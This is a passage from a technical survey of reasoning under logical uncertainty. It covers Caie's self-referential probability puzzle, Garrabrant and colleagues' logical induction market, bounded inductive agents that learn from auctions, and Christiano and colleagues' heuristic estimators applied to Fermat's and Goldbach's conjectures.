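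Joyce's accuracy argument is that a set of probabilities is unacceptable if another set is more accurate in every world. Caie points out that whether G is true depends on the probability the reasoner gives it, so he counts only the error that a set of probabilities would have if she adopted it. The table applies this rule to several choices of probabilities, using squared errors.

| P(G) | P(not G) | G would be | Total squared error |
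|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | true | 2 |

The first row, where the two probabilities add up to 1.5, has the lowest possible error. The best coherent choice is the second row, which has twice the error. The reflection principle also leads to the second row, so the 2013 construction does not answer Caie's second argument.

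Joyce's original test would reject the first row in favor of the third, because the third has a smaller error whether G is false (0.125 versus 0.25) or true (1.125 versus 1.25). But someone who moved from the first row to the third would make G true, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

Bets on G have a similar problem. Suppose she must buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if G is true, at a price equal to her probability for G. If her price is less than 50 cents, G is true, so a bookmaker buys the ticket and she loses more than 50 cents. If it is 50 cents or more, G is false, so he sells her the ticket and she loses the whole price. She therefore loses at least 50 cents at any price, whether or not she is coherent. With the probabilities in the first row, she loses 50 cents on G and nothing on "not G". With those in the second row, she loses 50 cents on each.

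### What else Caie's rule would require

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's version of the accuracy argument because it recommends large departures from the probability axioms. It can require different probabilities for obviously equivalent sentences. If someone gives G probability 1/2, then G is false, so the most accurate probability for "G and G" is 0. The rule can even favor negative probabilities unless they are excluded in advance. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own probability lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2, the most accurate probability for it is −1/4, which makes it false and gives a squared error of 1/16.

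Giving up coherence does not restore exact self-knowledge either. Under Caie's rule, the best probability for the sentence "my probability for this sentence is at most 1/2" is exactly 1/2. That makes the sentence true, so an agent who follows the rule gives only 50% probability to a true claim about her own probability.

The recommendations also depend on how one measures error. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence for which the two best options are to give it probability 0.5 and its negation 0, or to give them 0.6 and 0.2. The sentence is true in both cases. The squared errors sum to 0.25 for the first option and 0.20 for the second, but the absolute errors sum to 0.5 and 0.6. Absolute error matches the losses in a betting version of Caie's rule, so his accuracy rule and the betting rule can require different probabilities.

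These results make Caie's rule unattractive, but they do not identify his mistake. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein argue that beliefs should fit the world, and that a belief is no better for changing the world to fit itself. They therefore distinguish the accuracy of *holding* certain probabilities from the effects of *adopting* them. A reasoner, on their account, judges alternative probabilities by how well they fit the world as her present probabilities have made it.

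Campbell-Moore agrees, but under this approach someone who knows her own probabilities can never settle on one for G. If she gives G probability 1/3, G is true, so the most accurate probability is 1. Once she moves to 1, G is false, so 0 is more accurate. At 0, G is true again. Whatever probability she gives G, another looks better to her, so by this standard none is rational.

She could avoid this cycle by calculating expected accuracy from her present probabilities, without using her knowledge of which world is actual. Whatever coherent probabilities she had, she would then expect no others to be more accurate. But this test is too lenient. Campbell-Moore imagines Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads. Her probabilities are coherent, so they pass the test, even though she is badly wrong about what she believes.

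Campbell-Moore concludes that a person in this position should not use her probabilities as betting prices. This blocks the Dutch book, but she can no longer use her probability for G to decide which bets to accept.

### Ranges and suspended judgment

Another response is to stop requiring a single number for G. Campbell-Moore restates the self-knowledge requirement so that a reasoner must be certain of a claim about her own probabilities only if the claim is true under a formal theory of truth. The theory leaves some self-referential sentences undecided, and these may have only a range of probabilities, in some cases from 0 to 1. The revised requirement is consistent, and the approach can satisfy a suitable form of the Gaifman condition, but some of the ordinary axioms no longer hold. For example, "the liar sentence is true or it is not" need not have probability 1. According to its abstract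 on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore's 2021 chapter *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* uses a related theory to find indeterminate states of belief that do not undermine themselves. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) argues that the rational response to the probabilistic liar is to suspend judgment.

Caie has since become more cautious about what his example shows. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, he attributes the recommendation of incoherence to a broader view, that people should adopt whatever probabilities they expect to have the best results for accuracy. He is unsure whether the recommendation refutes that view or is a surprising discovery about rationality. He also argues that in a much wider class of cases, some opinions seem reasonable and others do not, but the view permits every set of probabilities, forbids every set, or cannot assess any.

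## Logical induction, which treats beliefs as market prices

Because no coherent prior over PA is computable, anyone who computes her probabilities must violate the probability axioms somewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues use a betting rule to decide which violations a reasoner with limited time should still avoid. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for a share in every sentence, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Her prices satisfy the rule if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A sequence of daily price lists that satisfies the rule is called a *logical inductor*.

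### Shares, theorems and traders

If a share in Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents on day 30, the reasoner gives the conjecture a 98% probability that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. An algorithm computes each day's list of prices.

The reasoner learns theorems from a *deductive process*, a program that releases a finite number of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, by day n the program has released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner is like someone who follows a database of checked proofs and tries to predict what will be added to it.

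A *trader* is a program that places orders. On day n, it can run for a number of steps limited by some polynomial in n, such as n³. It then outputs a formula that determines how many shares to buy or sell from the prices up to and including that day. The formula must be *continuous*, so a tiny change in a price can change the order only slightly.

A trader can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50 cents, the trader can buy a tenth of a share of A and sell a tenth of a share of "not not A". The payouts cancel out whether A is true or false, so the trader gains a cent.

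Many bets take a long time to pay out, and some never do, so the rule needs a way to value shares in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every *plausible world*. Such a world assigns true or false to each sentence, consistent with truth tables and all the theorems released so far. It may contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

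Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day on, each purchase is certain to gain 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also buy shares in sentences that PA cannot settle. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process releases "A or B", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

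The *logical induction criterion* says that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

### How the rule differs from the Dutch book rule

Someone who sells a share in an unrecognised logical truth for 50 cents has accepted a Dutch book, but that one sale doesn't violate the logical induction criterion. She violates it only if a trader can find her mistakes within its available computing time and keep profiting from them forever. This answers the old complaint that a bookmaker may need to know a very complicated piece of logic to construct a Dutch book.

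Like the personally possible worlds in Hacking's repair, the plausible worlds include some with undetected contradictions. But Hacking's rule lets a bettor be 99% sure that each distant digit of pi is 7, as long as she has not calculated any of them. The logical induction criterion applies to her whole series of prices, and a trader can profit from that pattern.

The new rule is stricter than the old one about sentences that PA leaves undecided. A coherent reasoner may give such a sentence probability 0 without being open to a Dutch book. But in a market, a trader with one dollar can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, another 25 cents on a second share when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price falls to 0, the trader collects an unlimited number of shares for less than a dollar. The sentence is always true in some plausible world, and there the shares are worth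 an unlimited amount. The trader may never receive this money, but it still counts under the criterion.

### Pricing distant digits of pi

Savage's bettor wanted a price for a digit she could not compute. The digit of pi in position 2^n poses the same problem for a trader who has time polynomial in n on day n. The trader can name that digit but, as far as anyone knows, cannot compute it in time, though it can compute the nth digit. Suppose the market keeps pricing "the digit in position 2^n is 7" at 30 cents on day n.

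1. The trader sells one share for 30 cents. It will owe $1 if the digit is 7.
2. It waits until the deductive process has settled that digit. It makes no other trades in the meantime, so the unsettled bet can cost it at most 70 cents.
3. It then sells a share in the current day's sentence and waits again.

If a tenth of these digits are 7s, then after 100 settled bets the trader has received $30 and paid out about $10. A run of early 7s could put it a few dollars behind, but it exploits the market because its profits can grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. The same happens at any price that stays above 10 cents by a fixed margin, and a trader that buys can exploit prices that stay below 10 cents. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents.

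This argument assumes that the digits are *pseudorandom* for the traders, meaning that no efficient method of choosing which digits to bet on, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a series in which the long-run share of 7s is not 10%. Nobody has proved this about pi. If an efficient method could predict the digits better, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

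The general theorem covers any efficiently computable list of sentences that PA can prove or disprove and whose truth values are pseudorandom with some frequency p. As n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. This gives the inductive rule that Personal Probabilism lacked, but only for a long series of similar questions.

### Building the market

It is not obvious that any computable prices satisfy the criterion, since the traders see the day's prices before they trade and there are infinitely many traders. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that works for every deductive process:

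1. List all traders. The list contains every combination of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program runs out of time or produces something that is not a valid order, that trader does nothing that day.
2. Give each trader a budget. For every whole number b, make a copy of the trader whose orders shrink whenever they could put it more than b dollars behind in some plausible world.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), and only the first n traders take part on day n.
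4. Choose prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars that day, whichever world is real.

The weights ensure that the combined trader can never have a net loss of more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do the same. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2, so it would exploit the market too. But step 4 keeps its total gains below $1 (the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), so no trader can exploit the market.

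Step 4 adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

For example, suppose the trader orders 0.6 − q shares of a sentence priced at q dollars. It buys below 60 cents, sells above 60 cents, and does nothing at 60 cents, which is the fixed point. If it instead bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price, and there would be no fixed point. The continuity rule excludes such traders.

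The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough to keep the trader's gain to at most 1/2^n.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

A trader can profit from any price that keeps moving up and down. If a sentence's price repeatedly drops below 40 cents and rises above 60, for example, a trader can keep buying low and selling high without ever holding more than one share. Because a logical inductor can't be exploited this way, its price for every sentence converges to a limit, with no further condition needed.

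The limiting prices are coherent relative to the theory behind the deductive process if the theory is consistent and the process eventually excludes exactly the worlds that contradict it. The proof uses a trader for each possible violation of coherence. For example, if A and B were incompatible and the limiting price of "A or B" were less than the sum of the limiting prices of A and B, a trader could buy "A or B" and sell both A and B every day at a guaranteed profit.

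Demski's random-theory prior is also coherent in the limit, but a logical inductor has the advantage of guaranteeing properties of its prices before the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the framework, explains that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use that method to exploit the market.

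The clearest case is a list of theorems that can be computed efficiently. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general, and each output takes far longer to compute than the last. PA can still prove each case, because running the program gives a proof. For large enough n, the market prices "output n is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day n, perhaps billions of days before the deductive process proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often announced results without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

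The choice of day n for sentence n matters little. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form their own efficiently computable list, so the market also learns to price two new sentences correctly each day. The same reasoning extends to any pace that grows polynomially.

Prices also come to fit the relations between sentences whose truth values are still unknown. Suppose that each day brings seven new sentences, and PA proves that exactly three of them are true, but there is no quick way to tell which. The sum of the seven prices then approaches $3 as the days pass. Prices are therefore approximately coherent on finite days, but only for relations that an efficient program can list.

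Sensible prices can still look poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 80% of the time when she says 80%. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true or all are false, depending on whether some distant digit of pi is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. Yet if a group of a billion turns out true, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents so far will have been true.

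The calibration theorem therefore comes with a condition. It takes an efficiently computable list of sentences that PA can prove or disprove, and covers those that the market prices at about 80 cents on their assigned days. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often. If the bets are far enough apart for an efficient program to learn the earlier answers before the next bet, the average difference between price and truth approaches zero, which is a stronger result.

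### Keeping an open mind

If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the limit were 0, the trader that bought cheap shares with one dollar would exploit the market, and if it were 1, a similar trader that sells expensive shares would. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limit is at least C/2^k and at most 1 − C/2^k, where C is a fixed positive constant and k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The guaranteed distance from 0 and 1 is therefore larger for a short sentence than for a long, irregular one.

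A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a stronger guarantee, because a reasoner who gave each axiom an independent 50% chance would give the whole theory probability 0. A logical inductor avoids this for any consistent extension of its own theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. In the limit, it gives the first n axioms together a probability above some positive number that is the same for every n.

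The limiting prices can also predict empirical data if we add symbols for the successive digits of a data stream, which the original theory leaves unconstrained. These prices give every finite run of digits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it, and they give some runs far more than that prior does. They are uncomputable, so Putnam's argument does not apply to them.

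Dividing prices also gives conditional probabilities, although early results may be strange. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 100%. The daily prices conditional on B still form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom, so the traditional rule of conditioning still works for adopting a new axiom.

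### Prices for sentences about prices

PA can describe the market's algorithm, so for each day n it can express the liar-type sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". As n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents, and the share of true sentences among the first n returns to about 80% infinitely often.

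Garrabrant and colleagues explain this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you should lower your probability for it, and if you become confident that it is false, you should raise it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

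These sentences also reproduce Putnam's construction. If each true sentence about the 50-cent threshold is written as 1 and each false one as 0, the next digit is 1 exactly when the market gives 1 a probability below 1/2, which is Putnam's rule for defeating a predictor. The market therefore never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would gain about 50 cents a day. The market can't be exploited this way only because the continuity rule forbids that trader, which would have to react to arbitrarily small differences in price.

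The market's prices for other sentences about prices become accurate over time. This holds for any efficiently computable list of claims such as "the price of A on day n is between 30 and 40 cents". If the price of A is inside that range by more than a small margin, the claim's own price approaches $1, and if it is outside by more than the margin, the claim's price approaches $0. The margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass. This resembles the reflection principle of 2013, except that an algorithm computes the prices and the guarantee holds only in the long run.

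Logical inductors also have a form of *self-trust*. For an efficiently computable list of sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the market's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. So the reasoner does not expect to become more confident on average. She also defers to her later opinions. If she supposes that she will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, her present probability for it under that supposition is at least about 95%.

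Liar-type sentences would break the second rule if she could suppose exact future prices. Let A be the sentence "A's price next week will be below 50 cents." If she supposes that the price will be 50 cents or more, A must be false, so she gives it a probability close to 0. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold, which gives only partial weight to a future price barely above it.

### What becomes of the earlier impossibility results

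Each day's prices are computable, so they are incoherent relative to PA. In the algorithm above, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, and all other theorems have a price of zero. Only the limiting prices are coherent, and they are limit-computable, like the priors that Mercier and colleagues construct. Logical induction adds the guarantees about patterns, which apply to the computable approximations themselves.

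When the deductive process releases a theorem, a logical inductor removes some plausible worlds, revalues the traders' holdings and computes new prices, rather than conditioning on the theorem. It is not trollable, because its prices converge for any order of theorems that an algorithm produces. This holds even if a troll follows a program that looks at yesterday's prices before choosing what to prove, since computing the new prices requires only the theorems released so far. The troll may still cause large swings for a while, but he cannot continue them forever.

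Logical inductors avoid the conflict in Sawin and Demski's theorem by leaving some true Π1 sentences in doubt. If PA is consistent, the price of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

She can still become confident of every instance she might want to check. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 on day n. A rule that trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction would achieve the same, but it would also trust inconsistent theories for a very long time. Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth one by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

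Similar results hold for the halting problem. If an efficient method generates programs that all halt, the market's price for the claim that the nth program halts approaches 1 as n grows. If the programs never halt but PA cannot prove this, the market remains uncertain whether they ever will. Even then, its price for the claim that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, for any computable f.

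Logical induction only partly solves Glymour's problem of old evidence. As more traders join, the market can find new patterns in long-known facts, much as physicists did with Mercury's orbit. But it finds them by trying every efficient trader in turn. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain how someone like Einstein comes up with a theory.

"Logical Induction" considers seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner, and its algorithm has twelve of them. The algorithm was designed only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties follow from those two. It is inefficient, does not become certain of universal laws, and cannot direct effort towards questions that matter for a decision. The paper leaves open how well the algorithm handles old evidence and questions about what would follow if a theorem were false.

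### Guarantees without dates

Nearly all these theorems describe what happens eventually, and no algorithm can calculate how long that takes. Suppose one could, so that for each theorem and each margin it named a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. One could then find out whether any sentence A is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of A. If one turns up, A is a theorem.
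2. At the same time, treat A as if it were a theorem and ask the algorithm for a day for each of the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Check A's price on later days. If it ever falls short by the margin or more, A is not a theorem.

If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. This procedure would decide whether a given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no algorithm can do.

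The digits of pi show how slow learning can be. Suppose the digit in position N takes about N days to settle. The cautious trader makes its first sale on day 10, a bet on the digit in position 1,024, which settles around day 1,000. Its next sale is a bet on a digit whose position is a number about 300 digits long, so it takes about 10^300 days to settle. The trader needs many such bets to exploit a wrong price. Cleverer traders would profit faster, but Garrabrant and colleagues chose theirs to keep the proofs simple and give no useful bound on how much faster learning could be.

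The criterion also does not restrict prices on any particular day, since a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Early prices can therefore be arbitrary, as with Demski's random-theory prior, and the criterion does not determine what odds a person should accept today on Goldbach's conjecture. The particular algorithm may produce better early prices than the criterion requires, but the theorems do not establish this.

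Running the algorithm is also impractical. To check one candidate list of prices, the method in the proof goes through the combinations of truth and falsity for the sentences in that day's orders. Just 50 sentences have about 10^15 combinations, and the algorithm may have to check a great many lists. Its authors call the running time "abysmal" and compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's prior, which also can't be used directly but shares its basic structure with some successful statistical methods. They suggested testing a simplified market in a limited field, with very fast traders and approximate prices.

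A user also cannot focus the algorithm on a particular topic, such as sentences related to Goldbach's conjecture, because it works through all traders in a fixed order. Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the effort that thinking takes, which logical induction does not do.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a different objection, that the theorems guarantee a minimum level of eventual performance for a logical inductor but place no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do. They also provide no usable estimate of how much computation a given task requires. A theory that provided both the limit and the estimate could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments, so that they need not be run.

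Limiting traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. One could admit only traders whose running time grows in proportion to n. The market would then be easier to compute but would learn fewer patterns. This flexibility makes the method easier to adapt, but it also makes the criterion depend on which traders one chooses to consider.

### From prices to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that choosing the option with the highest expected value, calculated from a logical inductor's prices, fails because it requires claims about what would have happened under other choices. The agent sees only the reward for the option it takes, so it may underestimate another option forever. Choosing at random occasionally would solve this, but they do not think rationality should require it.

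They replace predictions about sentences with promises about rewards. An agent faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each choice. Before choosing, it estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its actual rewards.
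- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. It must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Their version of Savage's example shows how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can take a known amount x or the binary digit of pi in position 2^t, which is worth 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. The agent receives x whenever it tests this hypothesis, so it cannot go on rejecting it, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict these digits, the tests yield 0.5 on average, so its estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument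 applies to 0.499 and every other value below 0.5.

The agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x and 1/2, and by the first condition it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit in nearly every round where x is below 1/2, and x in nearly every round where x is above 1/2. The agent doesn't need a Bayesian prior over the digits to do this.

A boundedly rational inductive agent can also handle a decision problem that defeats a logically omniscient agent. A safe option gives a reward of 1/2. A second option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will choose the safe option, the second option is worth 1, so it should switch. If it will choose the second option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back. For the inductive agent, the hypothesis "take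 the safe option and expect 1/2" is always accurate, while the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it. The inductive agent therefore learns to take the safe option in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Hypotheses bid by promising rewards, but none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts its promise as an estimate. The winner then pays what it promised and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that exaggerates loses money. Every hypothesis also gets a small regular allowance, which adds up without limit and lets it try again after bad luck. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so it cannot keep the estimates too high.

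The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses in it. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit must itself take longer than that limit.

Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 1. One can design the agents to normally cooperate and to test other hypotheses only in rare rounds when their opponent defects. When they test the hypothesis that defecting yields 1, they get 0.2, which gives them a reason to reject it.

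The general theorem shows that in any two-player game, such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee with a fixed choice. These patterns include almost constant defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the criterion alone does not predict how a particular pair will behave.

FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that a version of FairBot with limited resources distinguishes only between finding the proof within its budget and not finding it. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to a statement that a program has neither proved nor disproved.

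Oesterheld and colleagues' theory has some of the same limits as logical induction. It describes what an agent learns in the long run, not what it should do the first time a question comes up. They argue that no theory could be used in practice to decide what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agents also aim only at the reward for the current decision, ignoring its effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build such an agent from a logical inductor that makes some of its choices pseudorandomly. They leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would also make an agent's estimates approximately coherent.

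## Estimating from arguments that fall short of proof

The guarantees for logical inductors and for the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues apply only in the long run. Yet mathematicians often form a confident opinion about a new question within minutes, without a proof or a record of similar questions to learn from. A common method is to count cases and treat them as random.

Fermat's equation is aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers. There are roughly N³ ways to choose them between N and 2N. For each choice, the difference aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is a whole number of size up to about Nⁿ. If these differences behave like random numbers of that size, each has about a 1/Nⁿ chance of being 0. The expected number of solutions in this range is therefore about N³/Nⁿ, or N^(3−n).

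The total is the sum of this over N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For n = 2 the terms grow, and solutions such as 3² + 4² = 5² are indeed plentiful. For n = 4 each term is half the one before, so the total is finite, and for larger n it is smaller still. For n = 3 the terms are all about the same size, so the total grows without limit and the count predicts infinitely many solutions, although there are none.

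Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, work through a finer version of this count. It gives a 2.8% chance that the equation has any solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger n together. Further facts about fourth powers then change the first figure:

| Fact taken into account | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
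| No solution has 6 as the larger number on the left | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so only solutions without a common factor need counting | 1.4% |
| Both sides of the equation take values near the bottom of the range more often | 1.7% |
| Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The first correction takes one line of arithmetic. The only fourth power in the relevant range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴. After a modest number of such checks, the chance that no solution exists reaches 99.99%.

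For n = 3 the count predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million. A search finds none. If the count were right, this would have a chance of about 5%, so it is only a weak sign that the count is wrong. There is a formula that turns any solution in cubes into a larger one, which explains the result. With more work, one can show that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so the absence of small solutions means there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 100% to 0.

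In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. There are N⁴ choices, each with a 1/N⁴ chance of being a solution, so the count again predicts a sparse but endless supply. This time the prediction was right. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The crude count does not distinguish this equation from the one with cubes.

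### Independence until an argument shows a link

These calculations use ordinary deduction except in one step, which multiplies two probabilities as if the events were unrelated. Christiano and colleagues call this the *presumption of independence*. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the estimate for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

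The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2. A number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so if the two were independent, both would be prime with a chance of about 1/(ln N)². That gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N, which grows without limit as N increases. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4, divisibility by 5 by 15/16, and so on through the primes. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

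The same reasoning, applied carelessly to x and x + 1, predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. An estimate of this kind is therefore uncertain in two ways. The numbers may be unusual by chance, which the percentage takes into account. Someone may also notice a link between the events, and even a percentage of 100% doesn't account for that.

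Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages that Wikipedia listed as unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard nobody can check how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

Their proposal is to supply that standard. A *heuristic estimator* would be an efficient program that takes a formal description of a quantity, together with a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It resembles a program that checks proofs, in that people have to supply the arguments. But a proof checker gives no opinion until it receives a complete proof, whereas an estimator always returns a number. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

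- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- The estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
- A proof that X is at least 0 can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate for X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument links X and Y, the estimate for XY is the product of their separate estimates.

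The fourth and sixth are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "links". The authors knew of no estimator with all six.

Simple methods of estimation, such as taking the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds, can give inconsistent results. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0, so their true sum is 1.

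Another candidate goes through a calculation step by step and treats the inputs of every step as independent. Christiano and colleagues try it on a logic circuit with three inputs. It estimates a 47% chance that the output is 1 for random inputs, but the true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two intermediate results depend on a shared input.

Their best attempt also tracks how intermediate results vary together, using arguments to determine which of these relationships to track. It has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If no argument covers the relationship between X and Z, the method sets their covariance to 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square cannot be negative.

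The estimate can be repaired in this case. If X and Z are related only through Y, their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes a sensible 0.42. The authors do not know how to extend this repair efficiently to more complicated relationships among many variables. They also do not want to replace negative estimates with 0, because that discards the information behind them and can break the second property.

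### Reasons compared with track records

A heuristic estimator would be an algorithm, so it could not be coherent relative to PA. It only has to respect the proofs it is given. It also does not update by conditioning. The estimate for cubes went from 1 to 0, which is impossible under conditioning.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By default, an estimator would treat a claim like this about all numbers as an endless series of independent claims and give it a probability of 0. But an even number near a million can be split into two parts in about 500,000 ways, and each part has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. The expected number of ways to write it as a sum of two primes is therefore about 2,600, and the chance of there being none is around e^(−2,600). This chance shrinks so fast for larger numbers that the total for all of them is still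 negligible. The argument raises the probability that the conjecture holds for all large even numbers from 0 to almost 1, without anyone testing a case.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of reasoning *deductive* and contrast it with *inductive* reasoning from examples. Suppose someone wants the sum of 2^256 terms, computes a thousand chosen at random, and finds that each is 7. An inductive reasoner concludes that the sum is about 7 × 2^256, while a deductive estimator corrects its estimates for only those thousand terms.

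The inductive answer is better for many purposes, and mathematicians use it constantly. Asvin G.'s *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* describes them running calculations that might raise their confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%. But a sample cannot explain why the terms are all 7, and Christiano and colleagues are looking for that explanation.

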